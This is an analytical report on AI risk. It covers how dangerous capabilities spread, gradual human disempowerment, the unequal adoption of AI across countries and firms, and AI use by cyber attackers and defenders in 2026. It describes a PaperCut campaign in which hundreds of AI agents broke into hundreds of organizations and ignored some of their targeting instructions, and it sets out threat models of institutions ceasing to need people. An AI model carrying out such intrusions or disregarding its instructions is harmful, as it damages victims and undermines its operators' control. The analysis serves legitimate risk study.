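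| | Now | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the dangerous capability | $1 billion | $10 million | $10,000 |
| Who can afford to train it | Large company | Smaller firm too | Hobbyists too |
| Original cost of what $1 billion now buys | $1 billion | $100 billion | $100 trillion |

The dangerous capability spreads even though the large company keeps its lead. The company would normally discover such capabilities first and could use its better models to protect others, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

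This kind of defence can fail. A lead shrinks when performance reaches a ceiling, as it did for programs that read handwritten digits, which passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s. Some harms are also easier to cause than to prevent. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker model.

Their basic model assumes that each group's spending is constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only models they have trained themselves. They then relax all three assumptions. Large developers have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret, which widens their lead. But subscriptions and open-weight models give people access to systems they could never afford to train. In the example, if the smaller firm published its model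 after two years, the hobbyists would get the capability three years early. Open-weight models currently trail the frontier by months, so a policy of limiting a capability to 10,000 people may not work for long.

### When institutions stop needing people

Some dangers come from ordinary users, without any attacker. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small part of their annual income, but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He suspects that savings of less than 1 percent could persuade half of humanity.

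Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe such a danger in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but also simply because institutions need them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and about 60 percent of national output goes to labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have money to spend, which they have largely because companies need their work. If AI did the work instead, most of this income would by default go elsewhere, and companies would produce for whoever received it.

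Taxing AI companies and giving people the money could make governments less responsive to their citizens, just as states that live on oil revenue are often less responsive than states that depend on taxing their citizens. People would then be more dependent on a government that had less need of them.

Early adopters put pressure on everyone else, roughly as follows:

1. A company lets AI make decisions about purchasing and investment, and becomes faster and cheaper than its competitors.
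2. Competitors that insist on human approval lose customers and investors, until they copy it or shrink.
3. Expecting automation, people stop learning the affected skills and employers stop teaching them, so the human alternative gets worse.
4. Companies that profit from AI lobby against limits on it, while governments adopt it for fear of falling behind other countries.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe much the same process and add that it becomes hard to reverse, because essential services come to depend on AI and people forget how to run them without it. Chin classifies the process as unintentional and involving many agents, and concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed as AI is integrated into society. Testing one model before release can't do much about a problem that arises from everyone's use of AI.

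The early steps are plausible because companies already compete in this way. Whether AI can replace people almost everywhere is much less certain. In the study of GitHub developers, extra AI-written code was still held up by the need for human effort, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. This effect may be temporary. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so good wages in the early years would be weak evidence against their argument.

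### Pockets of low adoption

A country that rejects AI to keep its people influential could lose influence over the rest of the world. Suppose two economies start out equal. One adopts AI everywhere and grows by 8 percent a year, while the other abstains and grows by 2 percent. After 20 years, the abstainer is almost 50 percent richer than it was, but its share of their combined output has fallen from 50 percent to 24. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the most powerful economies might then be the ones whose people had the least power. They also argue that human culture could flourish and still be marginalized as AI comes to shape most of what people read and watch. They compare this to the many Indigenous cultures in North America that are in some ways more vibrant than ever but marginal within modern states.

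How much a low-adoption group loses depends on how much competition it faces. An exporter that refuses to use AI may quickly lose orders. A court has no direct competitor, so a country could require human judges for decades if it accepted the extra cost. But judges can't protect people's influence for long if the government no longer needs the public's cooperation and stops obeying court rulings. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and to work much less well if only some countries adopt them.

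Groups that can still function without AI could keep it possible for people to regain control. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI permanently disempowers people only if they have no realistic way to regain their influence. A hospital whose staff can still run a ward without AI, or a country that still trains its own officials, would preserve some of the knowledge needed to take back control, even if it had little power in the meantime.

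*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios of this kind for all assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. If progress stalled while AI still needed a lot of human help, companies would go on needing people, and those who had adopted less AI would be under less pressure to catch up.

### Restriction can concentrate power

Keeping powerful AI away from most people is also dangerous. Boaz Barak's July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* describes a trade-off between controlling AI and distributing it. If only a few people can use the most advanced models, they may gain large advantages over everyone else. Barak wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have strong models so that they can monitor the government and make themselves heard. He works at OpenAI, which benefits from wide distribution, but says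 the essay doesn't represent the company's views.

In one of the essay's scenarios, terrorists use AI in an attack that is serious but not catastrophic. The US government panics and restricts all new models, so only AI companies and national security agencies use the frontier ones. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually, one side believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Very few people have access to the best AI in this scenario, and they cause the disaster by acting out of fear.

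Barak accepts narrow restrictions aimed at measurable risks, and sees a model's refusal to answer dangerous biological questions as a way to gain time. For models that companies run on their own servers, Barak also relies on monitoring. This should deter people with something to lose, such as a North Korean intelligence officer who might risk a refusal but not an alert that exposes the whole operation. Monitoring would not deter Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, although it could help the police catch some of them in time. It also doesn't work for open-weight models that people run on their own computers.

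Wide access to AI would help citizens watch their government, but it may not be enough to answer Kulveit and colleagues' argument. People can have excellent AI advice and still lose their bargaining power if nobody needs their labour or taxes.

### Whether the next user attacks or defends

The proliferation argument and the case for helping defenders catch up differ mainly in their assumptions about whether the next person or organization to get a powerful model is more likely to attack or to defend. Wider access adds to the danger if that user is a likely attacker, but withholding the model from a likely defender leaves a gap that attackers can exploit. Most users will neither attack nor defend, so the danger of wider access depends on whether the few attackers cause more harm than the defenders prevent.

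Suppose a million more people and organizations get a model that is good at hacking. One of them uses it to do $50 million of damage, while a thousand hospitals and small firms each use it to prevent $100,000 of losses. Wider access then prevents twice as much damage as it causes. If the model instead helps with biological weapons, one attacker might kill millions of people, and a thousand hospitals with the same model could do little to prevent it.

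Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, though perhaps not at first, because attackers may adopt it sooner. Barak is less sure which side it favours in biology. Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure.

The disagreement about infrastructure depends partly on why organizations are slow to fix their software. Barak stresses staff shortages, which AI agents could relieve by giving even a small hospital a round-the-clock security team. Hendrycks and colleagues point to systems that can't stop running for an update and to software whose developer has gone out of business. An AI agent might be able to write the missing fix, but a power plant would still have to find a safe time to install it.

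## How unequal AI use is among countries, people and firms

All four views of risk make assumptions about who uses AI and how much. For example, the proliferation argument depends on the number of users, and the case for helping defenders depends on which organizations lag in using AI. The best figures cover ordinary people and firms, and many come from companies that sell AI. Microsoft estimates that 18.8 percent of the world's working-age people used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026. The share was 73 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 13 percent in Thailand, according to RYT9's *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (2026), a Thai newswire story about the September edition of Microsoft's report.

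### How Microsoft estimates a country's use

Few countries have surveys of AI use that allow comparison with others, so Microsoft starts from computers that run its Windows operating system. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain how they turn records from these computers into the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use AI:

1. They take Windows users who share their data with Microsoft and were active for at least 90 minutes in a month, and find the percentage who visited ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot or a similar service.
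2. They multiply this by a factor for how common computers and tablets are in the country. The factor is 0.1 in the country with the fewest devices per person and about 1 in the best-equipped countries.
3. They estimate use on phones by multiplying the result by the country's ratio of mobile to desktop internet traffic.
4. They add the shares for computers and phones, then subtract the product of the two so as not to count people who use both twice.

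If d is the share for computers and r the traffic ratio, the overall estimate is d + rd − rd². Suppose 30 percent of Windows users use AI in each of two countries. The richer one has a device factor of 0.9 and a traffic ratio of 0.8, so its estimates are 27 percent for computers, 22 percent for phones and 43 percent overall. The poorer one has a device factor of 0.3 and a traffic ratio of 1.5, so the corresponding estimates are 9, 13.5 and 21 percent. The richer country's overall estimate is about twice as high, even though Windows users in both countries are equally likely to use AI. The adjustment is sensible because people without devices can't use AI, but it also means that part of the strong link between AI use and national income comes from the method.

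The weakest step is probably the treatment of phones, which assumes that the balance between phone and computer use is the same for AI as for the rest of the internet. Where most people go online by phone, the estimate depends on the habits of the minority with Windows computers, who are probably better off than their neighbours. The method also assumes that using AI on a phone is statistically independent of using it on a computer. Misra and colleagues expect this to inflate the totals slightly. But if everyone in the richer country who used AI on a phone also used it on a computer, the true share would be 27 percent instead of 43.

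In some countries, including parts of Europe, most Windows users refuse to share their data. For these countries, Misra and colleagues mix the observed rate of AI use with the global average. If people share data at half the average rate, the country's own figure gets half the weight, so an observed 30 percent would become 25 percent if the global average was 20. This makes these countries look more alike than they really are.

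Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) repeats the warning that data are also thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. China has roughly a fifth of the developing world's working-age population, so an error of 10 percentage points in its figure would move the average for developing countries by about 2 points. That is more than the average has risen in any period for which Microsoft has published data.

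Despite these problems, Microsoft's series is the most useful for comparing countries, because it covers many AI products and tries to count people. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) compares it with Anthropic's figures on the use of Claude and OpenAI's country rankings for ChatGPT, but each of those covers only one company's product. Errors that stay constant over time affect the trends in Microsoft's series less than the levels. The bigger limitation for a risk assessment is that the series doesn't measure how deeply people use AI.

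### The gap between the Global North and South

Microsoft divides the world into a Global North of wealthy industrialized countries and a Global South of developing ones. The figures for 2025 come from its *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), those for early 2026 from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and the latest from RYT9.

| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | Ratio |
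|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap that Microsoft calls a widening divide has grown in percentage points, but the ratio between North and South has barely changed. Microsoft also reports that in the first quarter of 2026 adoption grew more than twice as fast in the North, where it rose by 2.8 percentage points, as in the South, where it rose by 1.3. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by 11 percent in the North and 9 percent in the South. In the second quarter, it grew by 4.7 percent in the North and 5.2 percent in the South, a difference that rounding could explain.

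The choice of measure also affects which countries seem to be advancing. The ten countries where AI use rose by the most percentage points in the second half of 2025 all had high incomes. But Microsoft's list of the largest percentage increases since early 2025 includes Laos, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Vietnam and Cambodia. Percentage points are better for measuring how many more people have whatever benefits AI brings, while percentage increases are better for judging whether poorer countries are keeping pace.

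The averages also imply that roughly two thirds of AI users live in the Global South, despite its lower rate of use. The world figure of 18.8 percent is about a fifth of the way from the South's 16.2 percent to the North's 28.8 percent, so about a fifth of working-age people must live in the North. At these rates, they make up about a third of users. For the proliferation argument, this means that a policy covering only users in rich countries would miss most AI users.

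If the South kept gaining 0.8 points a quarter, it would reach the North's present level in about four years, although its new users would mostly get current models.

The United States is home to the leading AI companies but ranks only 21st in AI adoption, at 33.0 percent of its working-age population, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report. This supports the earlier point that national adoption is a poor guide to where a takeoff might begin.

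### Why people in poorer countries use AI less

A large part of the gap is a gap in access. Microsoft reports that 90.1 percent of people in the North and 65.7 percent in the South use the internet, and that 70.1 and 48.2 percent have basic digital skills. These figures make it possible to split the ratio for the first quarter of 2026 into three factors:

1.79 ≈ 1.37 × 1.06 × 1.23

The factor of 1.37 is the difference in internet use, 1.06 the difference in skills among people who are online, and 1.23 the difference in AI use among people with those skills. If the South matched the North's internet use and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to about 1.3. The split is approximate because the figures come from different sources and years, and because Microsoft's method builds device ownership into its estimate of AI use. Still, it suggests that people in the South who are able to use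 AI do so nearly as often as people in the North.

The kind of work people do may explain much of the remaining difference between countries. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) estimates how much of each country's work people could delegate to AI agents, given its mix of occupations. Across 101 countries, this estimate correlates at 0.86 with Claude use per working-age person. The study tested whether middle-income countries use AI less than their occupations allow and found no evidence that they do. Low-income countries used AI somewhat more than their occupations would predict.

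The correlation doesn't prove that occupations cause the differences, since rich countries have both more office work and more money for subscriptions. Anthropic's own models also rated the occupations, which may have inflated the correlation with use of an Anthropic product. But if the finding is right, a low national average may mostly reflect many farmers and builders. A bank in a poor country could then be using AI as heavily as a bank in a rich one, which would make the national average misleading for a threat model that involves attacks on banks.

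Language is another barrier. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found lower adoption in countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) cites an estimate that use in such countries is 20 percent lower than other factors would predict. In the paper's own data on a free Microsoft chatbot, people in Africa and Asia used English far more than the share of English speakers there would suggest, particularly where models handled the local language badly. A person who speaks only the local language may therefore get little use from a free chatbot, even with a phone and an internet connection.

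This barrier can fall quickly. The share of people in South Korea who use AI rose from 25.9 percent in early 2025 to 40.6 percent a year later, and in the latest quarter it rose more than in any other country. On a test based on the Korean university entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had scored 16 out of 100, while GPT-4o scored 75 and GPT-5 scored 100. Microsoft attributes much of the growth in use to this improvement. But the government was also promoting AI at the time, and a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli brought in many new users, so the effect of language is hard to isolate. South Korea also already had money and good internet connections. Better models in Malawi's languages would help fewer people, because fewer Malawians are online.

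### Differences within a country

National averages can hide differences in AI use larger than the one between the Global North and South. India's ten largest cities have about half of the country's AI users but less than a tenth of its population, according to OpenAI figures in *OpenAI ranks India among top AI markets globally, highlights adoption gap*. A resident of one of these cities is therefore at least nine times as likely to use AI as someone elsewhere in India, compared with a ratio of 1.8 between the Global North and South.

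Age also makes a large difference. *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (Gibson, 2026) reports that young people are almost five times as likely as older people to use AI in the mostly rich countries covered by the OECD's 2026 outlook for the digital economy. If this applies at work, senior managers and officials may have less experience with AI than young criminals or the staff they supervise.

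Reported AI use in the United States ranged from 18 percent in information businesses to 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This pattern is consistent with people using AI where their work suits it. It also means that a national survey of firms can produce quite different results depending on how many construction and farming businesses are in the sample.

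### Why surveys of firms disagree

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely. Misra and colleagues cite a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 78 percent of organizations used AI in at least one part of their business. In the US Census Bureau's survey from late 2025, the figure was 18 percent. McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample of all businesses and include many large companies, while the Census Bureau's sample represents American firms in general, most of which are small.

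Size matters because AI use among large firms is over twice the average, according to the OECD figures in Gibson's article. This is why the Census Bureau's figure rises to 32 percent when larger employers get more weight. Suppose that one firm in ten is large, that large firms employ 57 percent of all workers, and that 45 percent of large firms and 15 percent of small ones use AI. Then

- the share of firms that use AI is 0.1 × 45 + 0.9 × 15 = 18 percent, and
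- the share of workers whose employer uses AI is 0.57 × 45 + 0.43 × 15 = 32 percent.

The share of workers and the share of firms describe the same economy. I chose the inputs to match the Census figures, so they only show how the two shares can be compatible. The share of workers is more informative about the effect on output, because large firms produce more, while the share of firms is more informative about weakest-link risks.

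Estimates of AI use depend as much on how use is defined as on who is sampled, which is why the Census Bureau's figures from before and after it changed its question are not directly comparable. Surveys of individuals have the same problem. Misra and colleagues cite a poll in which 23 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT, whereas the August 2024 survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss found 40 percent using generative AI of any kind. Microsoft estimated 26.3 percent for the United States in early 2025, but it counts visits to particular AI services, so it may miss AI features that people use inside a search engine or a word processor.

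The person who answers for a firm may also not know how much its staff use AI. A clinic's owner can honestly report that the clinic has no AI while its doctors consult a chatbot on their own phones. Another owner might say yes because one employee uses AI, although the other forty never use it. The survey could therefore understate or overstate AI use, and a yes or no answer doesn't show whether the firm uses AI for its defences.

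### Wide but shallow use

Even firms that pay for AI often use it lightly. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that among people who used ChatGPT Enterprise at least once a month, 19 percent had never used its data analysis, 14 percent had never used its reasoning and 12 percent had never used search. Any survey would still count these people as users and their employers as adopters.

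OpenAI calls the difference between what AI can do and what typical users do with it the "capability overhang". The company measures depth of use in reasoning tokens, the units of text a model produces while working through a problem before it answers. Harder questions generally take more of them. OpenAI compares only ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who pay about $20 a month, because they have the same access to reasoning models.

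A "power user", at the 95th percentile of subscribers, uses seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, because power users send more messages and use almost three times as much reasoning per message. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many tokens as the median subscriber, even without counting the company's coding tools.

A sevenfold gap is fairly normal for quantities in which a few people far exceed the rest. If use followed a lognormal distribution, as such data often do, the top 5 percent of subscribers would account for about a third of all reasoning tokens. (The spread would be σ = ln 7 / 1.645 ≈ 1.18, and the top 5 percent's share is Φ(σ − 1.645) ≈ 0.32, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.) The users who matter most in a threat model are probably far out in the tail, so the median user would then be a poor guide to them.

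OpenAI also finds that, among more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users, subscribers in the leading countries use three times as many reasoning tokens as subscribers in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam have the highest averages despite being poorer countries, and Pakistan and Vietnam also rank near the top for AI agent use. OpenAI acknowledges that a likely reason is the $20 monthly price, which is a larger share of income in a poor country, so people who pay it may be unusually committed users.

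Multiplying the North's lead in the number of users by three would therefore not give its total lead. OpenAI's *The EU's AI Capability Overhang* (2026) separates breadth, the share of a population that uses ChatGPT on any plan, from depth, the reasoning tokens of the median Plus subscriber. A country where only a few enthusiasts subscribed could have very low breadth and very high depth. This is roughly the case where a low national average would most mislead anyone looking for capable attackers.

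OpenAI has a commercial interest in these findings. Its report recommends deeper use and promotes OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments the company's products and training. heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that heavier use would mainly benefit OpenAI, and objects that OpenAI equates more reasoning with more productivity. The objection is fair, because reasoning tokens measure the model's effort. An engineer who finds a flaw with one well-chosen question looks like a lighter user than one who needs ten attempts. The World Bank recommends that developing countries adapt cheap, specialized "small AI" to local languages and needs, and a clinic that did this well might use no ChatGPT reasoning at all.

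Depth also includes what people use AI for. Researchers on the early internet found that better-off people used it more for news and email, while others used it more for entertainment. Daepp and Slaughter found the reverse pattern across countries in 686,722 chatbot conversations from 2024. People in poorer countries used the chatbot more for school and paid work, and people in richer countries used it more for leisure. The correlation with national income was −0.64 for schooling and 0.69 for leisure. These were early adopters, so the pattern may have changed as more people started using the chatbot, but the result is evidence against the idea that people in poor countries mostly use AI for trivial things.

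Programming is the clearest exception to shallow use. Microsoft, which owns the code-sharing platform GitHub, reports that AI agents were involved in 83,000 proposed code changes there in May 2025 and 2.3 million in March 2026, a 28-fold increase, or a doubling about every two months. Over roughly the same period, the share of the world's people using AI rose by less than a fifth. Agent use on GitHub started close to zero, and Demirer and colleagues found that much of the extra code never becomes finished software. Even so, heavy use can grow much faster than the number of users.

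### Which gaps are closing

Comin and Mestieri found that across older technologies, adoption lags between countries shrank over time but gaps in intensity grew. They measured intensity as the amount of a technology relative to the size of the economy, so it combines adoption and depth of use. This history suggests that AI could reach most countries quickly and still be used unequally. Its adoption lags have been extremely short so far. Daepp and Slaughter found regular users of one chatbot in 227 countries and territories less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

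This makes access to ordinary AI far more equal than access to telephones was at the same stage. Ordinary AI has also become cheaper. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers a free chatbot and open-weight models, and Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use them two to four times as much as people in other regions. They have also spread in countries such as Cuba and Iran, where American services face restrictions. But access is becoming more equal mostly for people who are already online. Free software doesn't help the third of the South's population that is offline, and Microsoft estimated in its earlier report that nearly four billion people still lack the basics needed to use AI. Restricted releases such as Mythos have also opened a gap between the few selected organizations that can use the most capable models and everyone else.

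The gap in adoption isn't closing yet, and it is too early to know whether it will. The South might be following the North's curve with a delay and eventually catch up, or it might level off lower, as poor countries did with many older technologies. Both possibilities fit the present figures. The table projects each one. The first projection assumes that both groups follow the same logistic curve towards 100 percent, and the second assumes that adoption in the North stays at 1.78 times adoption in the South.

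| Use in the Global North | Use in the South if it is only late | Use in the South if it levels off lower |
|---|---|---|
| 28.8% (now) | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| 60% | 42% | 34% |
| 80% | 66% | 45% |
| 95% | 90% | 53% |

If the South is only adopting AI later than the North, the gap in percentage points will keep growing until about 59 percent of people in the North use AI, then shrink, so a widening gap is not evidence of a permanent divide. The ratio of the North's usage rate to the South's is more informative because it should start to fall noticeably as the North's growth slows. It hasn't done so in the year or so that the figures cover, but the North is still early on the adoption curve. If the ceiling on adoption depends on the kind of work people do, as *The Delegation Divide* suggests, catching up could require economies to change, which usually takes decades.

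There is no comparable series for depth of use. OpenAI's sevenfold and threefold gaps are single snapshots, and the ranking of Pakistan and Morocco suggests that depth among subscribers doesn't simply follow national income. Among individuals and firms, the rapid growth of AI agents in programming makes it likely that the heaviest users are pulling away from people who still use chatbots for simple tasks such as shortening letters. This divergence would differ from the one Comin and Mestieri found, because it could occur within a single city or office. OpenAI could test whether it is happening by publishing the same percentiles every year, ideally including its heaviest users, whom the comparison of Plus subscribers leaves out.

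## Do attackers adopt AI faster than defenders?

These figures don't cover attackers, who don't answer surveys about their use of AI. Researchers learn about them mostly from traces left on victims' machines, on the attackers' own servers and on decoy systems set up to attract them. Careful attackers leave fewer traces, so this evidence probably understates what the best of them can do. Evidence about defenders is also thin. GreyNoise, a security company that runs a worldwide network of decoys, points out that most public tests of AI's cyber abilities involve attacking, and few measure whether a model can help with defensive work, such as investigating a break-in.

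The events of 2026 give a partial answer, which depends on the kind of defender. The makers of important software have used AI to find flaws on a scale that no known attacker has matched. But attackers have sometimes exploited a flaw before organizations that only run the software, such as schools and hospitals, installed the fix.

### Why either side might move first

A criminal gang can start using a new model the day it comes out. It doesn't have to get the purchase approved, negotiate a contract or check whether patient records may be shared with the supplier, as a hospital might. If the model is open-weight, no supplier can cut off the gang's access.

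Attackers can also tolerate much less reliable AI than defenders can, so they can start using it earlier. If a gang's agent fails in 99 percent of its attempts, attacking 1,000 organizations still produces ten victims, and the 990 failures do the gang little harm. A hospital's security agent that handled 99 percent of 1,000 alerts correctly would make ten mistakes, and if each mistake locked a ward out of its patient records, the hospital would switch the agent off.

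Defenders have advantages too, but most of these belong to software companies. A software company has the source code, can legally test attacks on it and change it, and can protect every customer with one fix. It usually has more money than a criminal gang, and an AI developer may give it early access to a model. A school that runs a print server can do little except wait for the fix and find somebody to install it.

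### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to use the adaptation buffer by giving defenders a head start with Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security organizations.

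In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expects that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The project's roughly 200 partners were at most about a thousandth of that number. Choosing partners whose code many others rely on helps protect those others too, provided they install the fixes.

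The head start was also short. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months of the June announcement. If that is right, the first partners had 8 to 14 months before such models became common, and those who joined in June had 6 to 12.

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the project's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws while testing a new version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older AI model.

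Anthropic also used Mythos to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. In these projects, the obstacles that come after the search for flaws are easier to see. The May figures for flaws reported and patched come from Anthropic's dashboard, as quoted on a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The September figures come from an outside count by the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026).

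| Open-source flaws of any severity | May 22 | Early September |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 202 or 421 |

In September, Anthropic's detailed list marked 202 flaws as fixed, while its dashboard gave 421. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14 percent.

### From finding flaws to fixing them

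Anthropic concluded in May that progress on software security now depends on how quickly people can verify, disclose and patch flaws, because finding them has become easy. Somebody has to reproduce each flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report the maintainer can use. The maintainer then has to design a patch that doesn't break anything else. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

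The table suggests that Anthropic has adjusted to this. Between May and September, the number of possible flaws rose by only 14 percent, while the number of reports to maintainers rose by around 60 percent. But faster reporting helps only if maintainers can keep up.

In May, the low number of patches may have reflected timing, since the software industry customarily gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and much of that time remained. By September, the 90 days had passed for everything on the May list. Even if all 421 patches were for flaws on that list, they would cover only 26 percent of it. Excluding the 245 reports that Anthropic's list marks as withdrawn would raise this to at most 31 percent. The true share could be somewhat higher, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

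Part of the delay comes from AI's mistakes. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5 percent as serious and the maintainers only 51.3 percent. By May, independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the findings Claude had rated as serious and confirmed 91 percent as real flaws. Most reports therefore deserve attention, but many are less urgent than Claude's ratings suggest.

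Money and code ownership strongly affect how quickly defenders fix flaws. Companies that used Anthropic's publicly available security tool patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks, which Anthropic attributes largely to their fixing their own code. Credits for Mythos can help a volunteer write a patch, but they can't pay for the time needed to review it. On that view, the $4 million in donations went toward the scarcer resource, volunteers' time.

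The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the shortage of patches weird, objected that Anthropic wouldn't release details, and denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's own update cites tests that suggest otherwise, including the UK AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos was the first model to complete both of its simulated network attacks. If Schneier is right, restricting access to Mythos gave defenders less time than it seemed to, since attackers could already have found many of the same flaws with other models.

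An unpatched flaw on a confidential list is dangerous only if somebody else finds it, and there is some evidence that this happens. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, presumably because the maintainers or other researchers had found them independently. An attacker could also find such flaws and would have no reason to tell anyone.

### The PaperCut campaign

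A fix can also come too late for many users. Schools, companies and other organizations use the program PaperCut to manage printing. Its maker published a security advisory on August 27, 2026. GreyNoise reports that a probably Russian-speaking attacker began preparing on August 31 and got into the first real victim's system just under four hours later. When the full campaign started the next morning, AI agents broke into 11 organizations in 26 seconds and 78 within the first hour.

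By the end of September 2, the attacker had compromised at least 440 systems belonging to 395 identified organizations in 48 countries, using hundreds of agents that ran on a DeepSeek model. Project Glasswing's restrictions on Mythos didn't prevent this because a weaker model was enough to compromise organizations that hadn't fixed a known flaw.

The campaign also shows how much error an attacker can tolerate. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, among them Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa. GreyNoise's figures include 20 compromised systems in countries on that list, or about 5 percent of the total. The attacker carried on despite these errors, whereas a company whose AI ignored instructions this often in dealing with customers might face lawsuits.

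When GreyNoise last looked, the agents had collected passwords or similar credentials from 280 of the 440 systems, but had gained full control of the network at only 12 organizations. Defences explain at most part of this gap, because the attacker hadn't yet followed up on every break-in. Where the attacker gained full control, it took between 5 and 144 minutes. GreyNoise saw a commercial web firewall stop at least one attack, and concludes that ordinary protective measures still help against AI agents.

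The attacker's reason for wanting the access is unknown. Earlier break-ins through PaperCut had led to extortion, so the attacker might have planned to extort the victims or sell the access to a gang that would.

### The PHP flaws

The flaws that caused the most alarm in 2026 did far less known damage. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in it in 2024 but saw no way to exploit them, so nobody fixed them. In 2026, a group called Calif used AI to turn the bugs into working attacks and told the foundation that maintains PHP. Other organizations have similar lists of old bugs that seemed too minor to fix, and they now need to review those lists again.

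The largest web hosts got the fixes during a confidential period of several months before the public release on October 21. Some attackers may also have known about the flaws before then. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a statement from Amazon's security team that someone tried to attack one of its decoys on October 17, four days before the release. Whittaker suggests that a few skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves.

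The release set off a rush of exploitation attempts. By the next day, Cloudflare, which protects many websites, had counted millions of them and Japanese banks had gone offline, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). Dozens of experts then said in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026) that most of the published attack programs worked only in ideal laboratory conditions.

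On October 26, there was still no report of mass exploitation. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes successful attacks on decoys that a researcher had made easy to attack. It also reports that the firewall maker Palo Alto Networks had retracted its claim that attackers had used the flaws to break into a European government agency.

Three days later, the security company Dream described a suspected Chinese campaign that had compromised 24 firewalls, mostly on October 23 and 24 (Greig, 2026, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*). Two were in an environment that appeared to be affiliated with the US government. On the other 22, the attacker had only left a way to return. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) calls the campaign AI-enabled. Dream found signs that the attacker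 had used Chinese models and had Anthropic's coding tool installed, but this doesn't establish how much of the work AI did.

The best attackers did far better than the average one. GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counts about 209,000 attempts against its decoys by October 28 and two successes, or roughly one in 100,000. The group that Dream tracked had narrowed its list to 240 firewalls and got into one in ten of them. The first rate is per attempt and the second is per target, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is far too large for that to explain. A forecast based on the typical attempt would have missed the one campaign known to have reached a government-affiliated network.

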